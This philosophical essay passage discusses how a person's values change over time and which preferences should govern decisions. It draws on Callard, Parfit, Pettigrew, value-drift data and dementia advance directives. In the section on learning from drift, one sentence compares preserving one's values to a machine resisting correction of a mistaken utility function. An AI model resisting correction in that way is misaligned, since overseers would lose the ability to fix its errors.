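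The aspirant can't fully explain why she goes. Callard says the aspirant acts on a "proleptic" reason, which stands in for a better reason she expects to grasp later. Until then, she may need help from reasons she already understands, such as a promise to buy herself chocolate if she stays awake through the slow movement. The chocolate can't be her whole reason, since she could eat it at home.

Neither the hedonistic nor the realistic rule describes well a person who goes to concerts to acquire a taste for the music. Suppose that, by her present taste, a term of concerts is worth 2 and evenings at home are worth 5, but that the concerts are worth 9 by the taste she will acquire. The realistic rule counts only her present taste, so it recommends staying at home. The hedonistic rule counts the enjoyment she will get after her taste changes, so it recommends the concerts, but it would also recommend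 a pill that made her love the hum of her fridge. She would refuse the pill because she thinks the music, unlike the hum, contains something worth hearing.

One could repair the realistic rule by adding 4 to the concerts' value for the student's present wish to become a music lover. The concerts then get 6 against the alternative's 5, which correctly predicts her choice. On Callard's view, though, she has no basis yet for choosing the number 4, because how much she should want to love music depends on what she still has to learn about it.

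Callard also denies that people acquire new values through a single decision, which is her main disagreement with Paul. Long before they have a child, many people look after their friends' children and imagine having their own, and they keep learning to be parents for years after the birth. This gradual process gives an aspirant many chances to stop, but each time she reconsiders, she relies on preferences that the earlier steps have already changed.

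That is a serious difficulty, because a recruit to a cult may go through something very similar. At first he suspects that the leaders understand something he doesn't, and every meeting makes a little more sense to him than the last. He might feel exactly as the music student does. Telling the two apart requires looking at things outside their experience, such as whether the group lets the recruit talk to people who have left.

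### Parfit's nobleman

Values can also change without anyone trying to change them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only if his wife agrees. He tells her that his ideals are so essential to him that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. He makes her promise never to agree to revoke the document, even if he asks her to, and in middle age he does ask.

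The young man follows the realistic rule, because he foresees what he would do with the land later and judges it by his present ideals. The document is a commitment device, but it is more flexible than Fernando's because the young man's wife can release him. Parfit suggests that she may feel unable to do so, since she made her promise to the young man and his older self can't speak for him.

The nobleman gives up much of the advantage of involving his wife by asking her to refuse in all circumstances. At 45 he might tell her that he has grown used to comfort, an argument he would have despised at 25. Or he might tell her that moneylenders on a neighbouring estate took the land from the peasants within two years, and that a cooperative would protect them better. He might well have welcomed that argument at 25. She could instead have promised to agree only for reasons that he would have accepted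 when young.

The risk of this arrangement is that the older man knows what used to move him and can invent a story about moneylenders when he really wants the comfort. If he is likely to be a good liar and his wife can't check what he says, the strict promise is safer.

The German panels only partly support his pessimism. As people aged, they came to value security and conformity more, but they also came to care more about others. These are averages, however, and presumably few of the people in the panels had an estate to lose.

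### How many people give up a commitment

The nobleman feared what people now call value drift, a gradual change in what a person fundamentally cares about, usually without a decision to change. There is little data on value drift, and much of it concerns effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.

Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to charity, estimated in 2015 that roughly 5% to 6% of its members stopped giving each year. At that rate, about a quarter would stop within five years. In 2018 Joey Savoie, who starts charities, looked back at 38 people he had known in the effective altruism movement about five years earlier and judged that around half had dropped out. In 2019 Peter Hurford estimated from repeated surveys of the movement that about 60% of people were still involved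 after four or five years.

These samples have different weaknesses. Savoie relied on his own acquaintances and judgement of who had left. Hurford matched email addresses from one survey to the next, so anyone who changed address or skipped a survey looked as if they had quit. The pledgers had made a formal promise, so they were probably more committed than most. Giving What We Can also had to guess what had happened to members who stopped reporting their donations.

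In 2014 the research group now called Faunalytics surveyed more than 11,000 American adults and found about five former vegetarians and vegans for every current one. More than half of those who gave up the diet did so within a year. But many had started for their health, and someone who tries a diet for a month may never have cared deeply about it.

None of these figures measures values directly. Like the woman with logarithmic utility, a donor whose income falls may stop giving without caring any less about charity. More than a third of the former vegetarians said they were interested in going back to the diet, so some of them probably still cared about their original reasons for it. Values can also drift without changing the figures, since a monthly bank payment to a charity may continue for years after the donor has lost interest.

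Projecting the figures over a whole life would be riskier still. A steady loss of 6% a year would leave only about 8 pledgers in 100 after 40 years. But the least committed people probably leave first, so the rate should fall over time.

### Guarding against drift and learning from it

A person who cares about something has a reason to protect her concern for it, because she will do less for it if she stops caring. She may also expect the change to come from causes she wouldn't accept as good reasons, such as tiredness or making richer friends. Suppose a woman gives away 10% of her income and lowers the share by half a point each year. No single cut seems important, but after 20 years she gives nothing. By then she may be content and have no wish to recover her old values.

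She can take this into account when she chooses a job. Suppose she would give 5,000 a year in one job and 8,000 in a better-paid one if her values lasted, but she thinks there is an even chance that her new colleagues' way of life would lead her to stop giving. She would then give only 4,000 a year on average in the better-paid job, so by her present values it is worse for charity. An ignorant agent would overlook this risk and count the full 8,000.

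A person can also try to slow the change down. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) proposes designing self-modifying machines whose goals either stay fixed or change at a measured pace. A slower pace gives a person more time to notice a change and think about it. It wouldn't have helped the woman who cut her giving by half a point a year, because her giving was already changing slowly.

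The argument for allowing some drift is that present values may be wrong. Dietrich and List describe a man who lost his racist preferences after befriending a new neighbour. If he had followed the realistic rule and foreseen this, he would have avoided the neighbour or moved house. Guarding against drift protects bad values as effectively as good ones, much as a realistic machine resists correction of a mistaken utility function.

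Most adults are glad that nobody held them to what they wanted at 15, and they have little reason to think they have stopped making mistakes since. So if someone cares about being right, and not only about her present opinions, her present values can give her a reason to leave room for change. She has to accept that she can't say in advance which of her values will turn out to be mistaken, because if she could, she would presumably give them up now.

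Learning is hard to tell apart from mere adaptation. Elster suggests checking whether a change in preference reverses when circumstances do. Suppose a man moves from the city to the country and comes to prefer it. If he moves back and soon prefers the city again, he has probably just adapted to wherever he lives. If he still prefers the country, he has more likely learned something about the two places.

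The nobleman could apply a similar test by asking whether he would still oppose giving land to peasants if he lost his own. He could also ask, as Colburn's account suggests, whether he could admit that he changed his mind when he became a landowner and still keep his current view. Neither test is conclusive, because he might truthfully reply that running an estate taught him things about farming that he couldn't have learned at 25.

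It is reasonable to be more suspicious of a change in preferences that saves a person money, but a change that costs them a great deal, such as one that leads them to give their house to a cult, may be no wiser.

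## Which preferences should decide: present, past or future

People often want one thing at 30 and another at 50 without having been wrong at either age. Standard decision theory requires them to maximise expected utility but, as *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* points out, it doesn't specify which of their utility functions to use.

Anne and her partner John had always dreamed of starting a family. Anne now prefers travelling the world with him, but she expects that she would prefer a settled life if they had a baby. Suppose she can measure her past, present and future utilities on one scale.

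| | Settling down with a child | Travelling |
|---|---|---|
| Past Anne | 2 | 1 |
| Present Anne | 1 | 2 |
| Later Anne, as a mother | 2 | 1 |

### Present preferences only

Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2020 that an agent whose utilities may change should maximise expected utility by her present beliefs and utilities. On this view, Anne should travel. If her later self would want the exact opposite of what she wants now, she should stop her later self from getting it.

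The view that present preferences should decide fits the common idea that practical reasoning is about finding means to one's ends. It would be odd to take steps towards a goal one has given up or hasn't yet adopted. The view also doesn't require anyone to ignore the future. As Moss objected to Pettigrew, present utilities can already include concern for one's later wishes. A man who loves his work but expects to want to retire at 65 and go fishing may save more now because he wants his older self to be content. Adding his older self's utilities as well would count those later wishes twice.

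But he might not have that concern. He might despise the idea of a life spent fishing, and save less so that his older self can't afford to stop working. Derek Parfit imagined a more extreme case, a man who cares about his future in the usual way except that he never minds what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he will hate the agony as much as anyone. On the present-preference view, his choice isn't irrational. Some philosophers accept this, including Sharon Street, who defended the man in 2009.

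M-Phi's *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014), a blog post about choices like Anne's, objects that the view leaves out the self who will have the experiences. Isaacs can reply that most people care about that self. But then an older person's claim to consideration depends entirely on how much her younger self cared about her.

### Every time of a life equally

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that a reason doesn't lose its force because it lies in the future. Someone who will have reason to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks has reason to start learning it now. If he saw no such reason, he would be treating the present as the only real part of his life. One way to apply this to Anne is to weight each row of the table equally. Settling down then averages 1.67 and travelling 1.33, so she should have the child.

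If time makes no difference, though, past preferences seem to count as well. Richard Brandt described a six-year-old who decides to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. Few people think he has any reason to go at 50 if he no longer wants to. In a more serious example from Pettigrew, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but has lost that wish completely and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. If she wanted music for ten years and has wanted physics for one, counting each year equally would mean she should join the band.

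A defender can answer that satisfying a preference matters only while the person has it. On this rule, the man at 50 has no reason to take the ride. The rule works well for simple tastes, such as Erik's for violent rides. It also explains what is wrong with a joke by Pettigrew's brother, who said he wouldn't want to learn to like broccoli, because then he would eat it, and he hates it.

Pettigrew thinks the rule fails for deeper values. A woman writing a novel longs throughout to have finished it, but knows she will stop caring once it is done. She never has what she wants at the time she wants it, so the rule assigns no value to her writing it. Yet it seems sensible to work towards something one values, even if one won't value it at the end.

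The rule also makes it too easy to abandon one's values. Suppose Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. The conservation job would suit her present values to degree 6 and leave them unchanged. Police work would suit them only to degree 3, but it would gradually lead her to value conformity, after which it would suit her to degree 6.1. If we ignore the time she takes to adjust, the rule favours police work by 0.1. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if one were happy to drop it whenever another value was easier to satisfy.

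### Preferences about preferences

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people, unlike most animals, have preferences about which preferences to have. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested in 2006 that someone in Anne's position might ask whether she would rather be the person who prefers travelling or the one who prefers having a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes her as holding that big decisions aren't subject to rationality, so she wasn't offering a general rule for such choices.

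Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. If he spends more time with her, his preferences will probably move towards hers. His wish to value frivolity more gives him a good reason to do so, one that his present liking for seriousness would not give him by itself.

Anne may get less help, because her preferences about preferences can change too. She may be glad now that she loves travelling, and later, as a mother, be glad that she loves her settled life. Asking which of these second-level preferences she would prefer to have raises the same problem one level up.

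It is also unclear why the higher-level preference should win. Pettigrew imagines someone who enjoys reality television and wishes he enjoyed Handel, but who dislikes the snobbery of that wish. He could make his preferences consistent by learning to love Handel or by giving up the wish. The addict's case looks different because his health, family and job usually support his wish to be free of the craving. Those considerations give him the reason to resist, whatever level his wish belongs to.

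David Strohmaier suggests in his 2021 review of Pettigrew that higher-order utilities deserve more than the three pages they get, especially since they return later in the book. The complaint seems fair, because even if these utilities don't always take priority, a theory should explain why they matter so much to Giang. Higher-order utilities can still be a poor guide to well-being. Anne could want to be a woman who loves motherhood, become one, and be less happy than before. In a 2012 review, Maike Luhmann and colleagues found that parents' life satisfaction falls on average for several years after a birth.

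### Trusting one's later self

A person's later self has usually seen more, which suggests that she should defer to that later self. Bas van Fraassen proposed such a rule for beliefs in 1984 and called it Reflection. Under this rule, if someone thinks it equally likely that tomorrow she will be 60% or 70% confident of rain on Saturday, she should be 65% confident today. The same rule for desires would make a person's present utility for something equal to the probability-weighted average of the utilities she might have for it later, so if Anne expects to value settling down at 2, she should value it at 2 now.

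Drugs are the standard counterexample to the idea that people should now adopt the beliefs they expect to have later. Someone who has just taken psilocybin may know that in ten minutes he will be highly confident that he is floating in outer space, but he shouldn't believe it now. Brainwashing raises a similar problem for desires. A man who knows that a cult will make him want to hand over his house has no reason to start wanting to do so today.

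One could restrict the rule to changes that come about rationally. That excludes the drug and the cult, but the rule still requires too much. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Franklin would rather give part of his pension to health charities than to education charities, but he has noticed that people's priorities tend to shift toward education as they age. Neither priority is irrational, and Franklin's older self need not know anything that he doesn't know now. It is hard to see why Franklin should adopt his older self's priority now.

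People often defer to a later self by telling themselves they'll be glad they did something. This can go badly wrong, as in Pettigrew's example of Deborah. She has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about 40. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. Once she has a child, she will love that child and wouldn't swap them for any other, so if she conceives now, she will be glad she did. But that gladness would come from her bond with the child, and gives her no reason to conceive now rather than wait.

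Deferring to one's future preferences can also fail to give stable advice, because a person may come to prefer whichever option she didn't choose. Cheragh could write a novel that meets her present standards, but writing it would raise her standards so much that she would wish she hadn't. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay as they are and she will wish she had.

### What is really worth wanting

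Someone who thinks that some things are objectively more valuable than others can treat a change in values as a change of opinion about what is valuable. On this view, Blandine used to think that playing in a band was a very good way to live and now thinks that studying physics is a better one. The utility she assigns to each life is her best estimate of its objective value.

Pettigrew gives the example of Effie, who is 20 and could join the army. She thinks a soldier's life is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1, so she estimates its value at 5, which is also the value she gives a civilian life. By 30 she expects to be 90% confident in one of the two values for a soldier's life, which would make her estimate 8.2 or 1.8. She can't tell which it will be, and the average of the two is again 5. As long as she treats her later opinions as evidence in this way, her present estimates already reflect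 them.

Treating a later opinion as evidence doesn't always mean adopting it. Pettigrew uses an example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec in which ten people judge the same questions from the same evidence. On every question, nine of them are right and one is wrong, and nobody can predict who will be wrong. One of them starts out 90% confident in her answer and then learns that another member, picked at random, disagrees. Before she learned this, there was a 10% chance that she was wrong and a 10% chance that the other member was. Only these two equally likely possibilities remain, so her confidence should fall to 50%. If the other member had agreed with her, it should have risen to 100%.

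The view handles changing values neatly, but it requires a great many facts about value. Most people would agree that destroying the world is worse than scratching a finger. To settle Blandine's choice, there would also have to be a fact about whether physics is better than music, and by how much. Pettigrew finds this implausible. On a more modest version, only some comparisons have a right answer. Murder would then be wrong whatever anyone comes to want, but there would probably be no right answer to Anne's choice.

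### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew himself proposes treating Anne's past, present and later selves as a group that has to make one decision. He writes that the present self holds the power to decide and will soon pass it on, so she owes the others some consideration, much as a person does when choosing for friends.

The group should use Anne's present beliefs. Everyone who forms beliefs is trying to get at the truth, so it is fair for a person deciding for a group to consider the others' opinions and then rely on her own best estimate. But if she relied only on her own wants, the others could complain that she had ignored theirs. Pettigrew therefore keeps the present probabilities and averages the utilities.

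He doesn't let the selves vote on the options because votes can go round in a circle. Suppose three selves rank three careers as follows:

- Past self: music, physics, police work.
- Present self: physics, police work, music.
- Later self: police work, music, physics.

Two of the three prefer music to physics, two prefer physics to police work, and two prefer police work to music, so no career beats both of the others. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings into an overall ranking can always respect unanimous preferences, avoid letting one member dictate the result, and rank any two options using only the members' rankings of those two.

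Averaging utilities instead can occasionally overrule a unanimous preference. Suppose a woman and her later self both value staying at home at 6. The younger woman values moving to the coast at 10 if the weather there is stormy and 0 if it is calm, and she thinks there is an 80% chance of storms. Her later self has the opposite values and thinks there is an 80% chance of calm. Each gives the coast an expected utility of 8, so both prefer to move. With equal weights, though, the average utility of the coast is 5 whatever the weather, so averaging favours staying at home. Pettigrew accepts results of this kind because the selves' agreement is superficial, as at most one of them can be right about the weather.

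His rule has two steps. First, average the utility of each outcome across the selves:

U(outcome) = α₁U₁(outcome) + α₂U₂(outcome) + … + αₙUₙ(outcome)

The weights α add up to 1. Then use these averages, with present probabilities, to calculate expected utilities in the usual way. With weights of 0.1 for past Anne, 0.6 for present Anne and 0.3 for later Anne, the results are:

- Settling down: 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.4
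- Travelling: 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.6

Anne should travel. But suppose there is a second, equally likely later Anne who would love motherhood, valuing settling down at 5 and travel still at 1. The two possible later selves split the weight of 0.3, and the total for settling down becomes 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.15 × 5 = 1.85. The total for travelling stays at 1.6, so Anne should settle down and have the child, though her present preferences haven't changed. Settling down has the higher total whenever the probability of the second later self is above about 0.22.

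This calculation uses a mother's values to evaluate both lives. But if Anne doesn't have a child, her later self will probably still prefer travelling. Pettigrew's rule evaluates each life by the preferences of the selves who would exist in it, so later Anne's utility for travelling should be 2, not 1. That raises the total for travelling to 1.9, slightly above the 1.85 for having a child. Anne therefore has to forecast her preferences on both paths, and a survey of parents can help her only with the path where she has a child.

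### The argument for averaging

Pettigrew argues that if the group's utilities aren't a weighted average of its members' utilities, some weighted average would be closer to every member. Present Anne assigns a utility of 1 to settling and 2 to travelling, and later Anne assigns 2 to settling and 1 to travelling. If the group assigned 2 to both options, its utilities would be a distance of 1 from each Anne's. If it assigned 1.5 to both, which is the equally weighted average, that distance would fall to about 0.71.

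Both pairs of group figures make Anne indifferent between settling and travelling, so neither self has much reason to mind which pair the group uses. The choice of pair matters if there is a compromise, such as a year abroad with a baby, that is worth 1.7 to each self. Anne would rank the compromise last if the group figures were 2 and 2, but she would choose it if they were the averages. This favours averaging if the selves want a result near their own figures. A self who cared only about getting her first choice might prefer to toss a coin between settling and travelling.

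John Harsanyi proved a related result in 1955 without relying on distance. He showed that a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group and each member follow the expected utility axioms and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. The members must agree on the probabilities, so the theorem doesn't cover the two women thinking of the coast. Applying it to one person's selves at different times also means treating them as different people. Anyone who thinks only present preferences should decide will reject that starting point.

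### Setting the weights

Neither argument determines what the weights should be. Pettigrew thinks that rationality sets few limits on them but that some choices of weights are more reasonable than others, and he gives three reasons.

One consideration is gratitude. If past Anne worked hard and saved for years so she could raise a family, present Anne benefits from those sacrifices and owes past Anne's wishes some weight. Another is psychological connection, an idea from Parfit. People share more memories and beliefs with a self a year away than with one 40 years away, so they may give the distant self less weight. The last is similarity of values. A student who despises money might study business because he expects to care about money later, but he would feel alienated from his own choice.

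Susanne Burri's *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* tests these grounds on Fernando, whose later self, in the published book, wants to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets instead of leaving it to his children. Pettigrew says Fernando should commit the money to charity, and the closeness of his present values supports this. Burri then invents Fernanda, who wants portraits now but knows she will want to give to charity once she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit her money to the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give more weight to the morally better preferences, in which case Fernanda too would give to charity.

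Pettigrew's theory can include that addition, as Burri says. But she objects that it can also include almost anything else, so people have to know which considerations matter before the theory can help them. She still recommends the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

Another difficulty with weighting by similarity is that it gives the least weight to the later selves who disagree most with a person's present values, although they are the ones who make the choice hard. If the weights fall steeply enough as similarity decreases, Pettigrew's view leads to nearly the same choices as Isaacs's.

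The weights also shift as a person ages, because each self gives the most weight to those nearest to it. Suppose Fernando gives his present self a weight of 0.6 and his retired self 0.4. At 40, he favors the charity and would pay to make the gift binding. At 70, his retired self has the weight of 0.6, and he would pay to be released from the commitment. He can lose money both times. Pettigrew denies that being open to such losses makes someone irrational. Fernando could avoid them by giving every self the same weight at every age, but then the wishes he had at six would count as much as his current ones.

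### Scales, memories and descriptions

Anne's table assumes that a 2 means the same to every Anne. We can put the selves on a common scale by giving each self's worst option a 0 and its best option a 1. Settling down then scores 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 and travelling scores 0.6. But this removes the second later Anne's extra enthusiasm, since her 5 becomes a 1, like everyone else's best option. On this scale, Anne should therefore travel even if she might come to adore motherhood.

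Another way to compare the selves' preferences is to find something that matters equally to all of them. If avoiding a week of toothache is as important to Anne the mother as to Anne the traveller, she can measure how many such weeks each self would accept to get the life she prefers. This seems more promising, because parenthood probably changes how people feel about toothache less than how they feel about promotions. But Anne has to assume this, since each self's choices show only how much she wants one thing relative to another.

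Past utilities also depend on memory. Many mothers remember that giving birth hurt but can't recall how the pain felt, and people also misremember how much they valued an experience. Anne could assign probabilities to her possible past preferences, as she does with later ones. If she thinks it equally likely that she used to value settling down at 2 or at 1, the total for settling down in the first calculation drops only from 1.4 to 1.35. Blandine's past wishes might get much more weight, so a mistake about them could change the decision.

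Averaging over possible pasts is hard to reconcile with gratitude, though, because Anne owes something only to a past self who actually saved for a family. Perhaps she can treat this obligation like a debt she isn't sure she incurred. Someone who may have borrowed £10 from a friend has some reason to repay it, but a better reason to look for a record of the loan.

Pettigrew also admits that the advice from his rule can depend on how much detail a person uses to describe the outcomes. Suppose a woman is thinking of adopting a girl, Sophie, who is equally likely to be an introvert or an extrovert. Staying childless is worth 3 to her now and later, and raising Sophie is worth 2 to her now, whichever temperament Sophie has. After a year, she will have grown fond of Sophie's temperament, though she won't yet be able to tell which it is. She will value that temperament at 6 and the other at −2.

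If the outcome is described only as "raising Sophie", the later self will value it at 2, the average of 6 and −2, and the group's figure is 2. If the description includes Sophie's temperament, the later self values the actual outcome at 6, and with equal weights the group's figure is 4. The woman should stay childless on the first description and adopt on the second. She could always use the most detailed description she can think of, but she might not think of the detail that matters.

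### Advance directives in dementia

In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She painted much the same picture over and over and seemed to read her books at random, but he thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she got after developing dementia. Suppose she signed it at 60, and at 75 she has pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

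| View | At 60: should she sign? | At 75: should doctors treat her? |
|---|---|---|
| Only present preferences count | Yes | Yes |
| Each moment counts by the preferences held then | No | Yes |
| Preferences about preferences decide | Yes | No, if only those from 60 remain |
| Defer to later preferences | No | Yes |
| Defer only if the change is rational | Yes | No |
| Objective value decides | Depends on the value of her life with dementia | Depends on the same thing |
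| Weighted average | Probably, if closeness sets the weights | Probably, if closeness sets the weights |

On the present-preference view, Margo should sign the document, but anyone acting for her at 75 should ignore it. The weighted average can lead to the same result. Suppose the younger Margo values having doctors follow the document at 6 and treatment at 0, while the older Margo values treatment at 8 and going without it at 0. Doctors should follow the document if the younger Margo's weight is above about 0.57. If weight depends on closeness, the older Margo gets little weight at 60, because she is a distant self with very different values, and the younger Margo gets little at 75 for the same reason. Gratitude may justify giving the younger Margo more weight at 75, because her savings may be paying for the older Margo's care.

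Dworkin thought the document should carry authority. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or a walk, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so her earlier view is the only one she has. Dworkin allowed that there might be other good reasons to treat her, but held that treatment would violate her autonomy.

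The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that the woman with dementia still has interests and that doctors should protect them. She doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape. She also pointed out that people may sign advance directives with little idea of what living with dementia would be like. The dialysis studies support this last point, but they don't refute Dworkin's main one, because a woman could correctly predict that she will be cheerful and still not want her life to end that way.

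Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that the choice is less stark than Dworkin made it, because many people with dementia still value things and don't merely enjoy them. A man who can't remember last week may still take pride in helping with a medical study. If he has such convictions, his earlier view of what matters is no longer his only one. Her argument applies better to the early and middle stages of dementia than to the last ones, when a person may only be able to feel pleasure or distress.

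Someone writing a directive at 60 can make the conflict less likely, for example by refusing antibiotics only if she has dementia and also seems distressed for most of the day. If she turns out like Margo, doctors will treat her, but if she is distressed, they will let her die. She gives up something by limiting her refusal this way, because at 60 she may think a cheerful ending with dementia is worse than a distressed one.
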